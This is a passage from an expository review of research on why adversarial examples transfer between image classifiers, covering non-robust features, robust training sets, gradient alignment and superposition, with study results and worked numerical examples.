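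If the networks had learned only artifacts, the random-label network should score about 10% on these CIFAR-10 images. The fixed-rearrangement network should score below 10%, because visible features indicated the wrong class in its training data. The columns after the first are for test images built with increasingly robust models, with robustness measured by L2 training budget.

| Network under test | Ordinary images | Budget 0 | Budget 1/16 | Budget 1/2 | Budget 1 |
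|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with random labels | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained with a fixed rearrangement | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Robust, training budget 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 86.5% | 70.0% |

The random-label network scored more than twice chance on images built with robust models, though robust-feature leakage could explain some of this. Leakage cannot explain the scores in the second row, which are all above 10%. But on CIFAR-10 they exceed 10% by only one to four percentage points when the test images come from a robust model. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-rearrangement network did better on such images, scoring between 21.8% and 24.4%. The researchers put chance there at 11.1%, which is right only if the nine classes are equally common in the test set.

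These results are evidence that some non-robust features accompany visible ones. They do not show that most do, since the networks recognised far fewer of the constructed images than a standard network did. The construction may also have accidentally added fine detail to the test images. This is less of a concern for images built with more robust models, because small changes do not easily alter those models' responses.

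In the third row, a standard network correctly classified 79.9% of images containing the features of a slightly robust network, but only 58.3% of those containing the features of another standard network with the same design. The standard network's accuracy peaked at a training budget of 1/32. The researchers conclude that slightly robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks are more likely to learn them.

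The gap also arises partly because matching a standard network's features takes only a small change, so those test images still look like the random images they started from. The original object then competes with the added features. This probably also explains why the robust network scored 9.9% on these images, which is what we would expect if it recognised the original object and ignored the added features.

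Attacks on CIFAR-10 support the researchers' conclusion without this complication. They used ordinary PGD with an L2 budget of 2 and were tested on networks of other designs. Targeted attacks from a standard ResNet-50 were largely ineffective, while those from a slightly robust source, trained with a budget of about 1/16, worked much better. Untargeted transfer improved only slightly. The benefit of slight robustness therefore does not depend on the refinements in the later ImageNet attack.

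The results of Springer and colleagues suggest that the most fragile patterns differ from network to network, while the sturdier ones are shared. On the simplest reading of the 2019 theory, standard networks learn largely the same fragile patterns, so perturbations should pass easily between them. If the most fragile patterns do differ, a successful targeted attack is evidence that two networks share some of the sturdier patterns, but it is little evidence of what else each network uses.

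Whether a "sturdier" feature is robust in the formal sense depends on the budget. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 3 for their ImageNet experiments, thirty times the training budget of 0.1. A feature that survives a change of 0.1 but reverses under a change of 3 is non-robust by their definition. The common patterns could therefore be among the less fragile non-robust features, or they could be faint versions of visible parts. Entanglement makes this distinction less important, because the texture of a dog's nose might fit either description, depending on the budget.

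### Later studies of robust source models

Three later studies compare robust and standard networks on a larger scale or with newer designs. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied adversarial training to 36 network designs, including convolutional networks and transformers, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. For their main comparison, they used untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 on standard and robust versions of four small networks, then tested the perturbed images on both versions of eight larger ones. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on these images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

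| Source model | Standard receivers | Robust receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust sources harmed both kinds of receiving model more than standard sources did, by about 6 percentage points for standard receivers and 35 for robust ones. The robust receivers were already less accurate on unaltered images, so comparing sources down a column is more informative than comparing receivers across a row.

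Awad and colleagues attribute the result to features that robust networks share. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. On a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version of DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the entanglement account, but a few examples cannot establish why the attacks transferred. Attacks made using standard networks also transferred well to some closely related networks, such as from DenseNet121 to the larger DenseNet201, so robust training is not the only way for two networks to acquire similar features.

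Wang and colleagues measured similarity more directly. For each pixel value in an image, they recorded whether increasing it would raise the network's loss, lower the loss or have almost no effect, coded as +1, −1 and 0. They then averaged the cosine similarity between two networks' maps of these values over 100 images. The average was near zero when at least one network was standard, but consistently positive between robust networks, even when their designs differed.

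Transfer followed the same pattern when the researchers limited untargeted attacks to 4/255. PGD examples from one robust network fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, but even direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Transfer between robust networks succeeded about 18% as often as direct attacks, compared with about 3% for transfer from the standard ResNet-50 to other standard networks. Attacks on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, so a shared design did not help much when training differed.

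The near-zero similarity between standard networks doesn't rule out shared features, for two reasons. First, the measurement uses the loss on the true class, so it covers evidence for "dog" in a picture of a dog but not evidence for a target class such as "plane". Second, a small overlap can matter when the attack's budget is large. Suppose moving every pixel value by 0.5/255 in the most damaging direction would change a receiving model's answer. If the network were linear, an attack with a budget of 16/255 would need only about 3% of its effect to fall in that direction, and an overlap that small would look close to zero on a similarity chart.

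Djilani and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about robust sources when the receiving model was a standard ResNet-50. Across their attacks, standard sources beat robust ones by an average of 35.19 percentage points. One attack succeeded 49.36% of the time from a standard source and 17.95% from a robust one. Replying to Springer and colleagues, they say robust sources are harmful against non-robust receivers, but note that they tested only highly robust sources. The two studies also differ in several other ways.

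| Study | Training of the robust source | Attack | Effect of the robust source on standard receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | L2 budget of 0.1 | Targeted, 16/255 | Success rose from 43.2% to 72.6% |
| Awad and colleagues | L∞ budget of 2/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 26.6% |
| Djilani and colleagues | A leading published defence | Untargeted, 4/255 | Success fell by 35.2 points |

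The degree of robustness probably explains much of the disagreement. Springer and colleagues also found that transfer declined once the source became too robust, and in the linear example, attacks from a highly robust source have almost no effect on a standard receiver. The result for LGV, one of the attacks that Djilani and colleagues tested, is also consistent with this. LGV first trains the source model further at a high learning rate, which they suspect weakens the model's robustness. When they switched to a robust source, LGV's success rate fell only from 87.39% to 81.34%, perhaps because the extra training had left that source only slightly robust.

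The attack budget may also contribute. A change of 4/255 leaves little room to alter the visible patterns a highly robust source relies on, while 16/255 leaves much more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, untargeted PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled standard networks 78.5% of the time at 16/255, but they warn that attacks this large may succeed by damaging the image in general. Neither Awad and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues used targeted attacks to compare robust and standard sources, so the targeted evidence that slight robustness helps comes mainly from the two papers by Springer and colleagues.

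### Can people see the shared patterns?

If the common patterns are parts of visible patterns, people might be able to recognise them. A single perturbation from a standard network usually looks like noise, even when magnified, but averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the parts specific to each network and leave the shared patterns.

Averaging can reveal even a very small common part. Suppose the perturbations from any two networks have a cosine of only 0.02, because each contains the same faint pattern plus unrelated noise. The cosine between the common pattern and the average of n perturbations is then

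√(0.02n / (1 + 0.02(n − 1)))

This is 0.14 for one network, 0.41 for ten and 0.82 for a hundred. A pattern that is almost undetectable when comparing two networks would dominate the average of a hundred.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations in this way, using many networks for the same image, and found shapes in the average that people could identify. These shapes tended to mask the original object in untargeted attacks and to resemble the target class in targeted ones. The parts of the perturbations that contained the shapes could still fool networks on their own.

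This supports the view that the common part of a perturbation has visible meaning. However, it does not make that meaning visible in an individual perturbation, and averaging is designed to remove whatever the networks do not share. Recognisable patterns also do not always transfer well, as Park and colleagues showed with universal perturbations.

People can also respond to a pattern without noticing it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, which an attack on neural networks had altered toward different classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck. They chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, including when no pixel value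 had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

The effect was far weaker on people than on networks. A network may confidently call the altered photograph a cat, while a person still sees the original object and leans only slightly toward one version when forced to choose. The bias still followed the attacker's choice of class, so general image damage cannot explain it. The researchers attribute it to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. If so, people can detect some of the patterns that the 2019 theory calls invisible, but use them very little.

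## Do the shared features come from the data or from how networks are trained?

The argument from transfer combines two claims. The first, that ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the class, is only about the data. The second, that separately trained networks come to rely on the same patterns, is also about how networks learn, because a dataset may contain far more patterns than any one network uses.

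Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 equally useful fragile patterns, all perpendicular to one another, and each network gives equal weight to 100 of them. If chance determines which 100, two networks share one pattern on average. The cosine between their weights is then about 0.01, and an attack on one barely affects the other. If something in their design or training always leads to the same 100, the cosine is 1 and attacks transfer fully, even though the data are the same as before.

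Ilyas and colleagues emphasise the data, and at one point their paper describes vulnerability as "mainly a property of the dataset". In their replies to critics, Engstrom and colleagues say they do not believe the data alone are responsible, and allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features involved. Adversarial training supports the view that factors other than the data matter, since the same CIFAR-10 photographs produce a standard or a robust model depending on the training objective.

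### The robust training set

To test the role of the data, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but kept the training method the same. They built a robust training set using the copying procedure from their companion experiment, with a robust model as the source. Each new image started as a randomly chosen photograph, so any patterns in it that the robust model ignores should not predict the label.

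They then trained new networks on this set in the standard way. In another version, they started from random noise instead of a photograph.

| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, started from images | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
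| Robust set, started from noise | Standard | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

At the smaller perturbation budget, a network given standard training on the robust set was more than ten times as accurate under attack as one trained the same way on the original images. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered the new network's accuracy by at most two percentage points. The result also held when the new network's architecture differed from the source model's.

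Engstrom and colleagues use the robust set as a counterexample to explanations that blame vulnerability entirely on a standard part of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design. The new networks used the usual architecture and training method but were much less vulnerable, so the training images must matter too.

Training on the robust set transferred only part of the source model's robustness, however. Under attack at a budget of 0.25, one new network correctly classified 77.3% of its own training images, 62.5% of unseen images constructed in the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test images. About half of the drop came from imperfect generalization to new images, and the other half from the difference between constructed and ordinary images. An adversarially trained network also determined what the robust set contains, so the experiment cannot fully separate the influence of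 the data from that of the network's training.

### Fragile patterns in robust sets

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with L∞ attacks. At a budget of 3/255, a network trained on the robust set kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a standard model and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0%, 0.7% and 61.6%. Measured in L2, a change within the 8/255 budget can be about seven times as large as a budget of 0.25 allows, so the low accuracy at 8/255 does not contradict the 2019 result. But at both L∞ budgets, the network trained on the robust set was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

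The gap might arise because networks trained on the robust set have more model-specific weaknesses, which adversarial training would have removed. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their measure of agreement between networks. At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful attacks altered patterns that other networks trained the same way also responded to.

They then used a network trained on the robust set to build a second robust set. Images in the first set visibly resembled the classes in their labels, but images in the second looked more like their random starting images, as happens when a standard model is used to build the set. The network had apparently learned fragile patterns from images meant to exclude them.

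Crawford and colleagues argue that robust features contain many useful non-robust ones, so standard training on a robust dataset can recover the non-robust features. They conclude that a network's features depend on both the dataset and how the network processes its input. Their argument undermines the idea that the 2019 procedure removed non-robust features from the data. It also gives some support to the claim that these features are widespread, since they survived an attempt to filter them out.

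Li and colleagues tested robust sets with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. After standard training with labels, a network kept 18.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with PGD. With a robust set from a different source and an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 3.5% after training with labels and 2.7% and 0.2% after two kinds of training without labels. They infer that better data alone cannot make networks robust. The three L∞ accuracies are so low that they reveal little about which training method makes the best use of robust features.

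### The black-and-white squares

Nakkiran's black and white images show that training can make a network vulnerable even when the images contain no fragile pattern. White images have pixel values near +1 and black images have values near −1, with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. At the size of CIFAR-10 images, a white image and a black image are an L2 distance of about 111 apart, but the attack that fooled his network moved each image by only about 0.55.

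Two white images are typically only about 4.5 apart, so a network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, must output "black" for some white images and "white" for others close by. Its output must therefore change steeply over short distances. Nakkiran found that the network learned the correct boundary first. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, while continuing for 20 passes made it fragile. He reports that the example works only with both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

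Engstrom and colleagues agree that the example shows real vulnerability caused by overfitting. They also cite it as evidence that data matter, because standard networks trained on these images stay robust if there are no wrong labels or if training does not overfit. The two sides use "data" in different senses, since wrong labels are part of the training set but are not a pattern that predicts the class of new images.

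The squares example explains vulnerability but gives no reason to expect transfer between networks trained on separate samples, because each network would bend its boundary around different mislabeled images. Two networks trained on the same sample might bend it in the same places, so some transfer could occur. The relabeling experiment should fail in either case. If an attacker perturbs white images toward "black" and labels them "black", the only pattern that predicts the label is the colour, and a new network would learn the rule backwards. Overfitting of this kind may help make CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable, but it can't explain why networks trained on the shifted-label set learn to classify ordinary photographs.

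### Training without labels

If fragile patterns were in the images for any learner to use, they should also help networks trained in other ways. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They built robust and non-robust training sets with the 2019 copying procedure, using networks trained with labels as sources, and then trained new networks on each set by four methods.

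- Supervised learning trains a network to predict the labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for two randomly altered versions of one image, and different outputs for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the researchers have added to an image.

The last three methods use no labels, so the researchers measured what these networks had learned by training a linear classifier on their outputs, using the labels of the same training set. Each score is relative to accuracy on the original images, and the overall score is the lowest of the four.

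Each set's overall score is its score with the worst-performing method. On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 overall, with contrastive learning as its worst method. The non-robust set scored 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 overall, because another method did even worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust set scored 0.672 overall and the non-robust set scored 0.134, although the non-robust set scored 0.645 with supervised learning alone. The researchers also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and those features did not carry over to other methods either.

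Attacks followed a similar pattern. When Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 to raise its classification loss, its contrastive loss changed little, and vice versa. They also fitted linear classifiers to networks trained by all four methods and attacked each with the same classification loss. Attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

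Changing the training objective reduced agreement more than changing the architecture did, which is good evidence that the shared features depend on how networks are trained. However, the measurements counted any error as a success, so they do not show how often attacks transferred to the target class. Targeted transfer can also still occur when the objectives differ, because attacks made with slightly robust classifiers fooled CLIP, which had learned from captions.

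### Does a real feature have to help every learner?

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class. An important difference is that a backdoor pattern predicts labels only in images that the attacker has altered, whereas a network trained on non-robust features correctly classifies unaltered photographs.

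The low scores may also reflect what each training method rewards. A perturbation in the original relabeling experiment accounts for only about 0.13% of a typical image's squared variation, so a network trained to fill in missing parts of images can ignore it with almost no increase in its error. The copied sets had no limit on the size of the change, but their non-robust images still mostly resembled the random starting images. A network trained without labels can do well on them by representing the visible object, which is unrelated to the label. The linear classifier must then predict the label from outputs that may have lost the faint pattern.

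Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so a relative score of 0.307 is still above chance as long as the method reached at least 33% accuracy on the original images.

If one website adds a faint watermark to all its photographs of planes, and many of the planes in a collection come from that site, the watermark predicts "plane" in new photographs from the same collection. A classifier would benefit from using the watermark, but a network trained to fill in missing parts of images would gain almost nothing from it. The watermark would therefore fail the test across training methods even though it is a pattern in the data, and two classifiers that both used it would be vulnerable to the same attack.

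Accuracy on new, unaltered photographs is enough to show that the data contain fragile predictive patterns, so these patterns don't have to be useful to every learner. But usefulness to every learner is a fair test of the stronger view that the photographs alone determine what networks share, and non-robust features fail that test.

### Similar gradients and smooth losses

Other explanations start from the networks' loss functions. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* identifies gradient alignment and the size of the receiving model's gradients as conditions for transfer. A short calculation shows why both matter.

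For each network, let g be the direction in which a change to the image lowers the loss on the target class fastest, with its length equal to that rate. An attacker with an L2 budget ε moves the image along the source model's direction, g_A. For a small change, the receiving model's loss on the target class falls by about

ε · |g_B| · cos(g_A, g_B)

A direct attack on the receiving model would lower its loss on the target class by ε · |g_B|. The cosine between the two models' gradients is therefore the share of the direct effect that transfers. The length |g_B| measures how sensitive the receiving model is to changes in its input. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* links this sensitivity to the model's complexity.

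The formula assumes that the receiving model's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes slowly as the image moves. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the formula is off by at most βε²/2. Suppose the budget is 0.5, |g_B| is 4, and the loss on the target class must fall by 0.4 before the receiving model outputs that class.

| Cosine | β | Possible fall in the receiving model's loss | Outcome |
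|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 to 0.725 | Transfers |
| 0 | 1 | −0.125 to 0.125 | Does not transfer |
| 0 | 20 | −2.5 to 2.5 | Undetermined |

If the loss is smooth, a low cosine between two models' gradients rules out transfer. The smoothness is needed because gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may otherwise align a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on transfer and also concludes that transfer between smooth models with dissimilar gradients is guaranteed to be low.

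The paper then uses this result to train a group of networks that resist attacks designed for one another, by penalising similar gradients and steep losses. Penalising steepness in the region around the training images worked better than penalising it only at the images themselves, as the role of smoothness would suggest. The networks had the same data available, but the change in training made attacks transfer less between them, which is useful evidence that transfer depends partly on how networks are trained.

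If two networks have similar gradients for the target class, targeted attacks should transfer between them, and the degree of similarity predicts how strongly. But the gradients could be similar either because the networks learned the same predictive features or because they share biases. Gradient similarity therefore doesn't predict the result of the relabeling experiment, which depends on whether the shared direction helps to classify ordinary images.

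### Do networks with similar responses share attacks?

Researchers can also compare networks by their responses to ordinary images. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two networks agree on which images are similar. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared CKA scores with transfer rates for 20 convolutional networks and 14 attacks, and found no correlation that held consistently across networks.

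This is weak evidence against the shared-feature account. The networks' CKA scores all lay between 0.32 and 0.57, and most attacks had nearly the same transfer rate for every pair, so there was little variation to explain. Two networks can also respond similarly to whole photographs while relying on different fragile details. The transfer rates are hard to interpret too. Targeted PGD succeeded 75% of the time on average and untargeted PGD only 46%, which is the reverse of the usual order, so the two rates may not measure what their names suggest.

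Klause and Bunzel predicted transfer rates accurately for some attacks with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree used each network's number of layers as well as the similarity scores, and the same networks could appear in both its training and test pairs. It may therefore have learned which networks are easy to fool rather than how similarity affects transfer.

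### Superposition

Superposition is a more specific account of how learners create vulnerability. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and the network may represent each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. If there are more features than numbers, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small interferences.

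Suppose a network must decide which of four classes has the most evidence, but it can store only two numbers. Network A stores x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, where xᵢ is the evidence for class i, so classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4. Network B pairs class 1 with class 4 and class 2 with class 3. The evidence is (0.8, 0.55, 0, 0.1), so the correct answer is class 1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.1 tries to make network A choose class 2 by changing the evidence to (0.7, 0.65, 0.1, 0).

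| | Class 1 score before | Class 2 score before | Class 1 score after | Class 2 score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stored numbers | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the attack, and a network with room for all four values answers correctly. Network A outputs class 2 because the small changes to x₃ and x₄ also affect the scores for classes 1 and 2. In network B, those same changes cancel the attack's effect completely. A third network that paired the classes the way A does would make the same error.

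*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension. The paper makes only tentative claims about how far this applies in practice, but says that superposition could arguably predict transfer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In small networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet-18, they report only the second effect, which is weaker evidence for their proposal because adversarial training changes many other things about a network.

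### Transfer without fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger version of this task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

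They derive the best L2 attack for a linear network with such a bottleneck. To move an input from class s to class t, the attacker should change the evidence for class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

where each w is the direction that the network uses for a class. The changes that PGD found matched this formula closely, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many stored numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

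The researchers then varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together and trained networks from different random starting weights. Features that are often active together interfere most, so training tends to arrange them in ways that reduce the interference. When all the evidence was independent, networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in correlated pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

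These rates count any error, but the theory also covers targeted transfer. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves the products in the formula unchanged, so two networks whose directions have the same arrangement have the same best attack for each target class.

In this task, the bottleneck makes networks vulnerable, and correlations in the data make them vulnerable in the same way. Neither effect requires a fragile pattern in the data, since a network without the bottleneck resists every attack tried. An attack can transfer because the data caused networks to compress robust features in the same way, so transfer alone does not show that they share non-robust features.

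The evidence from photographs is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final classifier. They checked whether an attack's effects on uninvolved classes matched the interference between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer stored two numbers and 0.16 when it stored ten. Some of the 0.89 follows from having only two dimensions. If the class directions were evenly spread and each attack moved the stored numbers in a random direction on the target class's side, the average correlation would be about 0.64.

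Training settings had a similar effect without a built-in bottleneck. On the same data, strengthening weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. At the weakest setting, interference between the classes therefore explained little of how attacks worked, although interference between features in earlier layers might explain more.

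Networks trained from different random weights developed similar interference patterns, with correlations of 0.80 or more on all four image datasets. Visually similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. These shared patterns are necessary for superposition to explain transfer between image classifiers, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they present it as a complement to other explanations.

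Superposition alone predicts only part of the relabeling result. In the four-class example, a new network could learn the correct rule only through robust-feature leakage, which works with random labels but not with shifted ones. Networks trained on shifted labels still score above chance on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations there must also contain patterns that predict the target class in ordinary photographs and that networks weight more heavily than the visible object.
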